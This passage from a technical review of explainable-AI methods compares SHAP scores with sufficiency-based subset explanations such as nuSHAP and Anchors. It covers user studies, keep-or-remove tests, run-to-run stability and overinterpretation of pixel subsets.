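To address the objection that real models' outputs often vary smoothly, Létoffé and colleagues built a continuous model with two features that range from 0 to 2 and a limit on how fast the output can change. When the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second feature is, yet the Shapley values at $(1, 1)$ are again 0 for the first feature and 1/4 for the second. The example answers the objection in principle, but it is fragile. If the first feature is 0.9 instead of 1, raising the second from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, so the first feature no longer comes close to guaranteeing the output.

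In another of their models, the misranking holds over a range of inputs, though the model's output is discontinuous. Both features range from −1/2 to 3/2, and the output equals the first feature whenever that feature is at least 1/2. The first feature is then sufficient by itself, and the second is irrelevant. But when the second feature is 1, its score is 1/2, while the first feature's score is its value minus 1. The irrelevant feature therefore scores at least as high as the sufficient one, even in absolute value, whenever the first feature is between 1/2 and 3/2.

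### What the scores are meant to explain

The criticism assumes that if Shapley values correctly capture importance, they should be closely connected to the features that appear in minimal subsets. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states this premise explicitly, but a defender of SHAP can reject it.

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) explains that Shapley values divide up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. In the two-feature example that difference is 1/4. The average output is 5/4 for inputs with $x_2 = 1$ and 1/4 for inputs with $x_2 = 0$, so knowing that $x_2 = 1$ is a good reason to expect an above-average output. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output by 1/4 if we know nothing else, but lowers it by 1/4 if we already know that $x_2 = 1$. These two effects average to zero, so zero is the correct score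 for $x_1$.

A minimal subset instead shows which features keep the output at 1, regardless of whether 1 is high or low compared with other outputs. Camburu and colleagues likewise treated both kinds of explanation as correct for the film reviews they studied. In the lending example, a clean foreign record gets a positive score because it is good news about an applicant whose residency we don't know.

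The converse of the dummy axiom is also false, so a feature that scores zero may still change $v$ a great deal. And relevance is a crude measure of importance, because a feature counts as relevant even if it matters for only one input in a million.

Létoffé and colleagues call scores "misleading" if a relevant feature gets a score of zero or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. The examples show that Shapley values can be misleading by this definition, but not that they fail to measure what they are defined to measure.

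The critics have a stronger case about how people read the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva take a score of zero to mean that a feature made no contribution, as early work on Shapley explanations did. The rejected applicant wants to know what led to this decision, and being told that a foreign record helped is a poor answer when the lender never looked at that record. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues gives a separate reason not to read a score near zero as proof that a feature has no effect.

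Both sides attribute the surprising scores to the choice of value function (the "game") rather than to the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2019), an earlier paper with the same title, makes this argument. Marques-Silva and his co-authors agree, but they disagree with SHAP's users about which value function suits an explanation.

Defenders of Shapley scores have not always used the best argument in print. Huang and Marques-Silva do mention the objection that some methods aim to rank features rather than select a subset. Létoffé and colleagues quote a different defence from a 2025 paper, in which He and Shaposhnik cite SHAP's role in scientific discoveries and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. They are right about citations, but an independently confirmed discovery would be some evidence that the scores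 are useful.

Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP, and Marques-Silva (2026) was still arguing against it at a conference in July 2026, in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The examples justify a narrower review, limited to studies that treated a low score as proof that a feature had no influence, which may be wrong. The examples don't affect studies that used the scores to explain how predictions differ from the average.

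### Shapley values computed on sufficiency

The critics' alternative keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function to

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is a sufficient subset,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature's score is then the share of orders in which it completes a sufficient subset. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure a voter's power by counting how often the voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0.

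Relevant features always get a positive score under this rule, because a feature in a minimal subset completes that subset in any ordering where the other members come first and it comes next. Irrelevant features always get zero, because every sufficient set contains a minimal subset that does not include them. The rule also works for classes without a numerical order. For a model that returns a class number, ordinary SHAP scores can change when someone renumbers the classes.

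However, these scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also add up to 1 instead of to the difference between the model's output and its average output. A set of features that almost guarantees the prediction gets the same value as the empty set.

*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses counterexamples to address the last problem. It gives each minimal contrastive subset a weight equal to the number of inputs that differ from the original only in that subset's features and receive a different prediction. A set of fixed features gets that weight if it contains at least one member of the contrastive subset, because fixing that member rules out those inputs. The Shapley formula then divides each weight equally among the contrastive subset's members.

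In their example, any two of the three features are sufficient, so the plain sufficiency rule gives each feature a score of 1/3. The three pairs are also the contrastive subsets, and they have 1, 4 and 2 counterexamples. The new rule gives the features about 36%, 21% and 43% of the credit. For a decision tree, computing these scores takes only polynomial time.

Other proposals start from a list of all minimal subsets. Formal feature attribution, which Huang and colleagues describe, scores a feature by how often it appears in the list. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) notes that other researchers have borrowed further indices from the study of voting. One of these, the Deegan–Packel index, gives each minimal subset an equal share of the credit and divides that share equally among the subset's features.

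The lending model $A \cdot B$ shows how these rules treat a duplicate column. If we allow only applicants with $B = C$, the minimal subsets are $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$, and the contrastive subsets are $\{A\}$ and $\{B, C\}$.

| Scoring rule | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley values on sufficiency | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Share of minimal subsets containing the feature | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
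| Deegan–Packel index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Counterexamples ruled out | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Income and credit history tie under every rule when there is no copy. Adding the copy makes the sufficiency rule give income twice as much as the two credit columns combined, a larger distortion than conditional SHAP's. The last two rules preserve the tie here, but not for every model. If the bank approved anyone with a high income or a clean history, both rules would give each column 1/3, so credit history would get twice as much as income. Allowing impossible inputs gives $C$ a score of zero for $A \cdot B$, which avoids splitting credit history's score between its two columns, but it makes the scores depend on the formula again.

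### Comparing SHAP with nuSHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues implemented the sufficiency rule in a program called nuSHAP. It draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a sufficient subset. Proving that a subset is sufficient would be too slow for large models, so nuSHAP searches only a sample of inputs for counterexamples.

They compared the program with SHAP on 50 predictions from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Both methods used the inputs that SHAP had sampled. They measured the overlap between two rankings by taking the share of features in common among the top one, top two and so on up to the top five, and adding these shares with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The table gives the mean overlap, with SHAP's features ordered either by score or by absolute score. The last column gives the overlap expected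 from a random order.

| Data | Model | Features | By score | By absolute score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Connect-4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
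| Spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| SPECTF | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| COIL 2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| DNA | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores. This fits MNIST and perhaps COIL 2000, but mean overlap was well above the random level on all the other datasets, including iris, where it was 0.84.

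They also find it surprising that the overlap never reached 1. It can't, because the weights add up to only 0.97, or 0.94 for the four features of iris. The highest overlaps on corral, iris and mux6 equal these limits, so the two methods agreed completely on the top features for some predictions. The measure also depends heavily on the top position. Swapping the first two features in otherwise identical lists lowers it from 0.97 to 0.47.

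The clearest evidence of a real difference comes from corral and mux6. Each has six yes-or-no features, so only 64 inputs are possible, and the samples contained nearly all of them. The sufficiency checks were therefore almost exact, and SHAP also used its exact algorithm. The mean overlaps of 0.53 and 0.70 are well below the limit, so the two definitions often rank features differently in trained models as well as in constructed examples.

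The MNIST result is harder to interpret. The samples contained about 2,900 inputs per image, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 784 pixels, so a subset could easily appear sufficient on the sample without being sufficient for the model. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on a sample may not match the model. If many pixels had equal scores, their order would also be arbitrary. The lack of overlap may partly reflect these problems rather than a fault in SHAP.

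The comparison doesn't test which ranking is better, because it treats nuSHAP's ranking as correct. The paper's claim that nuSHAP is "guaranteed not to mislead" holds only under the authors' definition of misleading and, in these tests, only for the sampled inputs.

nuSHAP was faster on the digits, at 49 seconds per image against 281, and slower on several small tables. Since it reused SHAP's sampled inputs, these times may leave out the cost of producing them.

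### Scores for unconnected pixels

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) reports a more basic error. It studies networks whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses and whose weights are limited to 0 and 1, or to −1, 0 and 1. After the networks were trained on handwritten digits, some pixels had a weight of zero to every neuron in the next layer. Such a pixel cannot affect any prediction, so no minimal subset contains it.

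Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant according to SHAP if the absolute value of its score exceeded a threshold. On average, 47% of the pixels that passed were unconnected. The share fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 46% with 100,000 and 37% with a million.

SHAP's general-purpose software estimates marginal scores, and the exact marginal score of an unconnected pixel is zero, so the 47% most likely comes from estimation error. That would also explain why the figure fell as the sample grew. The fault in the two-feature example was different, because there the exact Shapley value was the problem.

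Besides a larger sample, another remedy is an estimator that reveals pixels one at a time and keeps the hidden pixels' replacement values the same before and after each step. Revealing an unconnected pixel then never changes the output, so its score is exactly zero in any sample. KernelSHAP does not guarantee this when it samples subsets, because it fits all the scores in one regression, and errors can spread to pixels that have no effect. Kar and colleagues do not say which SHAP estimator they used, but their result looks more like one from a regression.

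The result also depends on the threshold, which the paper does not report. A low threshold lets through many small errors. A higher one might remove most of the unconnected pixels, but it could also remove connected pixels with small effects. The percentage is hard to judge without knowing what fraction of the 784 pixels were unconnected, since about the same fraction of randomly marked pixels would be unconnected.

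The logical method avoids the error but takes longer and gives long explanations. For the networks with weights of 0 or 1, the faster of two solvers took between 3 and 8 minutes on average to find a minimal subset, which contained 98 to 214 pixels. For the networks that also allowed weights of −1, it took between 16 minutes and an hour, and the subsets contained 280 to 437 pixels.

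## How reliable subset explanations are in tests

Papers on subset explanations often claim that they help people more than attribution scores do. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, for example, Bassan and colleagues write that sufficient and contrastive subsets have helped people predict a model's output more effectively than additive scores have. They cite three works, including the Anchors paper.

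### The Anchors user study

Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME by asking 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course to predict what three models would do. One model predicted high incomes from census records, one predicted whether released prisoners would be re-arrested, and one answered questions about two photographs.

For the income and re-arrest models, students first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, and later a second. After each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new people. Each student used LIME for one of these models and Anchors for the other. The test with photographs was similar, with 20 questions before and after the explanations. Students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

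| Task | Explanations seen | Answered, LIME | Answered, Anchors | Correct when answering, LIME | Correct when answering, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | One | 89.2% | 43.1% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
| Income | Two | 78.5% | 62.3% | 89.9% | 87.4% |
| Re-arrest | One | 55.4% | 24.6% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Re-arrest | Two | 63.1% | 45.4% | 72.9% | 95.8% |
| First photograph | One round | 71.5% | 31.9% | 57.5% | 93.0% |
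| Second photograph | One round | 54.2% | 27.3% | 76.3% | 98.9% |

Students with Anchors were rarely wrong when they answered, and they took less time per prediction in every row, but they answered far fewer questions. Multiplying the percentage of questions answered by the percentage of those answers that were correct gives the approximate share of all questions that students got right. This share was higher with LIME in all six rows. After one explanation of the income model, for instance, students with LIME got about 61% of all questions right and 28% wrong, while those with Anchors got about 43% right and none wrong.

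Anchors therefore made people more cautious, which is useful when a wrong guess is worse than no guess. If students had tossed a coin instead of choosing "I don't know", they would have been right more often with LIME in two of the four income and re-arrest comparisons, and with Anchors in the other two.

The caution makes sense because a rule only applies to inputs that meet its conditions. In simulations with three datasets and three types of model, the average share of test cases covered by a single anchor ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. For one of the re-arrest models the average was 4.8%, but ten anchors chosen to cover as many cases as possible together covered about 50%.

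### When people have to answer

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested how well people could predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made predictions either for new inputs or for edited versions of the inputs explained, using film reviews and the Adult census records. Hase and Bansal removed the option of not answering and balanced the test so that the model was right half the time, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label.

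The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The last two rows regroup the same answers by type of test.

| Answers | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Film reviews | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| New inputs | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
| Edited inputs | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

Only LIME's gain on census records was statistically significant, so the results don't support the claim that subsets help more. They also don't establish that LIME beats Anchors, because the margins of error overlap widely and, with 39 tests over ten conditions, each result depends on about four people.

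A sufficient subset may not help people predict how a model will respond to an edited input. Anchors explained the positive prediction for one review by the single word "bittersweet". Participants had to say whether the prediction would change after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and some other changes were made. Anchors' rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the edited review.

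People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. In the Anchors study, 21 of the 26 students preferred Anchors to LIME. Hase and Bansal's participants rated LIME higher than Anchors on average for both types of data, and the researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 people a model that recommended loans more often to men than to women. Most participants had no expertise in machine learning, and each saw seven scenarios with one of six kinds of explanation display. To test comprehension, the researchers asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no.

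LIME's display had the highest average comprehension score, 41.2, followed by the two SHAP displays at 39.7 and 38.7, and Anchors at 23.0. People who saw Anchors also perceived less bias in the model than those who saw LIME or SHAP, and trusted it more, although it was biased.

The comprehension test favours scores, because two of the three questions ask for a feature's weight or direction, which a rule doesn't give. The study also compares displays more than methods, because Kaufman and colleagues gave all the displays the same feature order and contributions for each scenario, taken from SHAP by default. LIME's result is therefore weak evidence of how well its own scores would have done.

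Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested whether explanations improved people's own decisions. Their 288 participants accepted or rejected eight loan requests with no AI, with a prediction alone, or with one of four styles of explanation. Participants were no more accurate with feature scores than in the other conditions, which included rules. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the prediction, improved overall accuracy even though participants found them less understandable. Counterfactuals are closer to contrastive subsets than to sufficient ones. But people can decide better without understanding the model better, for example by following correct advice more often.

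Even a perfectly accurate explanation may not help most people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Highlighting showed which part of each graph the AI had used, with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% accuracy. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without it.

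Participants' predictions were less accurate when the highlighting was 70% correct than when it was 100% correct. They were no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. The study did not compare subsets with scores, but its results suggest that a more faithful explanation does not automatically improve understanding.

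The Anchors study supports the claim that rules help people avoid overconfident predictions when they are free not to answer. Shitole and colleagues' graphs raised accuracy when people had to choose an answer, but the subsets may not account for the whole gain. This evidence doesn't justify the general claim that subsets help people more.

### Tests that keep or remove features

A common alternative to user studies is to alter the input and measure what the model does. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model originally gave its predicted class, and let $p(x_S)$ be the probability of that class when only the features in $S$ are visible. Two measured scores are

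$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = p(x) - p(x_S), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(S) = p(x) - p(x_{\bar S}).$$

The first score is the drop when we keep only $S$, so lower is better, and the second is the drop when we remove $S$, so higher is better. Both apply to any method that selects features, including taking the features with the highest SHAP scores, but a good result is not a guarantee for every input.

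Redundant features make the two scores favor different explanations, as they did with the sufficiency and necessity gaps. If a bank approves anyone with a clean history in either $B$ or its copy $C$, then $\{B\}$ scores well on sufficiency, but only $\{B, C\}$ scores well on both. Listing both copies of the record therefore improves an explanation's comprehensiveness score but lowers its sufficiency score if the test penalizes length.

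Sufficiency tests can also expose a weakness in lists of top scores. In the earlier model $A \cdot B$, where $A$ is high income and $B$ is a clean history, if 90% of applicants have a high income but only 10% have a clean history, the conditional Shapley values for an approved applicant are 0.07 for $A$ and 0.42 each for $B$ and $C$. The top two features, $B$ and $C$, are copies of one record, and knowing both makes approval only 90% likely, whereas knowing $A$ and $B$ guarantees it. A ranking scores each feature separately, so it doesn't show that the second feature repeats the first.

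Masking can distort both measures, because the model may never have been trained on masked inputs. Suppose a network gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and still gives 0.8 when every word is masked. Masking the whole text lowers the probability by only 0.1, so the empty subset looks almost sufficient and the full text looks unimportant. Watson and colleagues' network had a similar fault, because it treated the unknown-word token as positive.

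A test can also make a sufficient subset look insufficient. If an image network treats grey patches as a sign of another class, greying out an irrelevant background lowers the original class's probability, so the background looks important.

Another approach removes the selected features and trains a new model on the incomplete inputs, so gaps are normal for that model. But the result describes the new model rather than the original, and as with LOCO, a feature looks unimportant if another feature duplicates it. Jethani and colleagues' evaluator has a similar limitation because it measures how much information the features carry about the class, not how the original model uses them.

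Baer and colleagues also note that the results of removal tests depend on how the test alters the features, can vary between predicted classes, and can disagree between versions of the test. Researchers can instead plant a known signal in synthetic data and check whether the explanation finds it, but a model may reach high accuracy without using that signal. Researchers can't determine from a single score which explanation is more faithful. For a fair comparison, they should at least give each method the same number of features and try more than one kind of replacement.

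### Do LIME and SHAP rankings track sufficiency and necessity?

Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, compared each method's ranking of features with rankings by sufficiency and necessity. They defined both for single features, using inputs close to the one being explained:

- **Sufficiency:** take nearby inputs that have a different value for the feature and a different prediction. Give them the original value and count how many switch to the original prediction.
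- **Necessity:** take nearby inputs that share the feature's value and the prediction. Change the feature and count how many switch to another prediction.

The tests used a linear classifier on three medical datasets. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the rankings, averaged over the different ways of choosing nearby inputs. A value of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Without ties, a value of 0.30 means two rankings agree on the order of 65% of feature pairs.

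| Data | Features | Sufficiency, SHAP | Sufficiency, LIME | Necessity, SHAP | Necessity, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Cervical cancer | 24 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Diabetes | 7 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

SHAP's rankings matched both properties better than LIME's on all three datasets, but neither ranking was a reliable substitute for measuring them. In the nuSHAP comparison, SHAP also partly agreed with sufficiency on most tables. However, Pawar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues, which found that the top-ranked features were neither necessary nor sufficient.

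The choice of nearby inputs, or neighbourhood, made a large difference. For heart disease, SHAP's correlation with necessity was 0.20 when the neighbourhood contained only inputs with the same prediction, and 0.61 when it contained only inputs with a different one. SHAP did best with a neighbourhood that used inputs with a different prediction and altered few features at a time, which raised its correlation with sufficiency by about 30% over standard SHAP. LIME, which needs examples of both classes to fit its linear function, did best with equal numbers of each and improved by 33%.

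SHAP improves partly because the sufficiency measure starts from inputs with a different prediction, so giving SHAP the same kind of input makes the two calculations more alike. The new scores are useful for a ranking that reflects sufficiency, but the improvement doesn't show that they are better for other purposes.

The study provides little information about redundant features. Pawar and colleagues assume that features are independent and change them one at a time, which can create impossible inputs when features depend on each other. Measuring features one at a time also misses combinations, such as income and credit history in the lending model.

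### Stability across repeated runs

An explanation can also change when the model and the input stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a neural network confidently rejected. In one run, SHAP's top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, the current account and credit history.

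The researchers ran SHAP five times per prediction on four datasets, each time drawing 100 new background rows to fill in missing features. They compared the top three features in every pair of runs and counted how often the difference exceeded a reference level derived from randomly perturbed rankings. For the neural network that produced the rejection above, the difference exceeded that level in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

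Explanations were least stable on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset with ten features and 45,000 borrowers, where the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. Choosing background rows more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. Explanations were much more stable on two smaller datasets, where the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

The scores themselves had barely changed. Practically no comparison between two sets of scores exceeded its reference level for overall distance. The ranking changed because several features had similar scores, so a small error could reverse their order. On the borrower data, confident predictions were sometimes less stable than uncertain ones.

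Replacing the random rows with cluster averages made the scores much more consistent. But on the borrower data, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on the full training data by more than the reference level. The averages change the value function, so the scores can be consistent yet measure something slightly different.

Hwang and colleagues studied only SHAP and left other methods to future work. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise left open how sensitive Anchors is to its search settings. There are good reasons to expect subset methods to be unstable too. Anchors estimates precision from random samples, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that anchors are not always unique. For example, if a bank requires a high income ($A$) and a clean history in either $B$ or $C$, the rules $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$ have equal precision and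 coverage, so the search objective favours neither.

The deletion loop involves no sampling, so it returns the same subset every time if the order is fixed and the solver answers every query. This consistency hides the arbitrary choice of order. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a minimal subset needs one column from each of ten pairs of copies. Two runs with independent random orders would share five of their ten columns on average and would return the same subset with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

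These subsets all contain the same ten reasons, so a test that compares column names would overstate how much they differ. The test should count known copies as the same feature. Partly overlapping features are harder to score, because replacing one with another may change the reason as well as the name. A comparison with SHAP should also vary the deletion order, since a fixed order would make the subset method look perfectly stable.

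A single run can be more misleading when the explanation is a minimal subset than when it is a full list of Shapley values. When exact copies of a feature have tied Shapley values, sampling error decides which copy ranks higher. The full list still shows both copies, but a minimal subset omits one. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several SHAP runs; the equivalent for subsets would be reporting several minimal subsets.

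### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

A subset can pass a sufficiency test and still make no sense to a person. In 2021, Carter and colleagues reported that image classifiers could make confident predictions from only small sets of pixels that people found meaningless. They called this overinterpretation. Bassan and colleagues cite the paper as an example of how subsets can help detect bias, but such a result could also be an artefact of masking.

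On the first interpretation, the pixels carry a real but spurious signal. For example, a certain shade along the edge of a photograph might be more common for one class in both the training and the test data. People might not recognise the signal because it is too faint or scattered to see.

On the second reading, the confidence is weak evidence about ordinary images. An image with most of its pixels masked is unlike anything in normal training data, and a network can give a confident answer to it without good reason. The search makes this more likely because it looks for subsets that keep the confidence high. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has more than $10^{86}$ subsets of 51 pixels, about 5% of the image. No search can try them all, but a search guided by the network's output can find a rare subset that keeps the confidence high by chance.

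In a question-answering example from the Anchors paper, the anchor for the answer "dog" about a photograph of a dog was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", but that question is nonsensical, so the answer proves little. It gave the same answer to "What floor is featured in this picture?", which reveals a real fault because someone might ask that question. However, it answered "white" to "What color is the wall?", so the word "What" did not determine every answer. The anchor's high precision applied to the questions that the method generated, not to all questions.

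For images, the simplest check that can help separate the two readings is to change the replacement values, for example by using blurred pixels or parts of other photographs instead of a constant colour. If the model's confidence disappears, the subset depended on the mask. If it remains, the evidence for a real signal is stronger, though all the replacements may still be unrealistic.

Another check is to train a new network on the selected pixels alone and test it on new images. High accuracy would show that the selected pixels carry information about the class. But that information could come from which pixels the search selected, as when L2X encoded a digit in the position of one pixel. A control is to scramble the selected pixels' colours while keeping their positions. If accuracy stays high, the network is predicting the class from the positions.

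Even if a signal in the data is real, the original network may not use it on complete images. To test this, we can copy the selected pixels into ordinary images of other classes, much as Adebayo and colleagues added hospital tags to X-rays. If the network often switches to the class of the copied pixels, it relies on them even when the rest of the image is visible. The pixels may also have some influence without changing the predicted class, because the rest of the image outweighs them, so it is better to measure the change in probability too.
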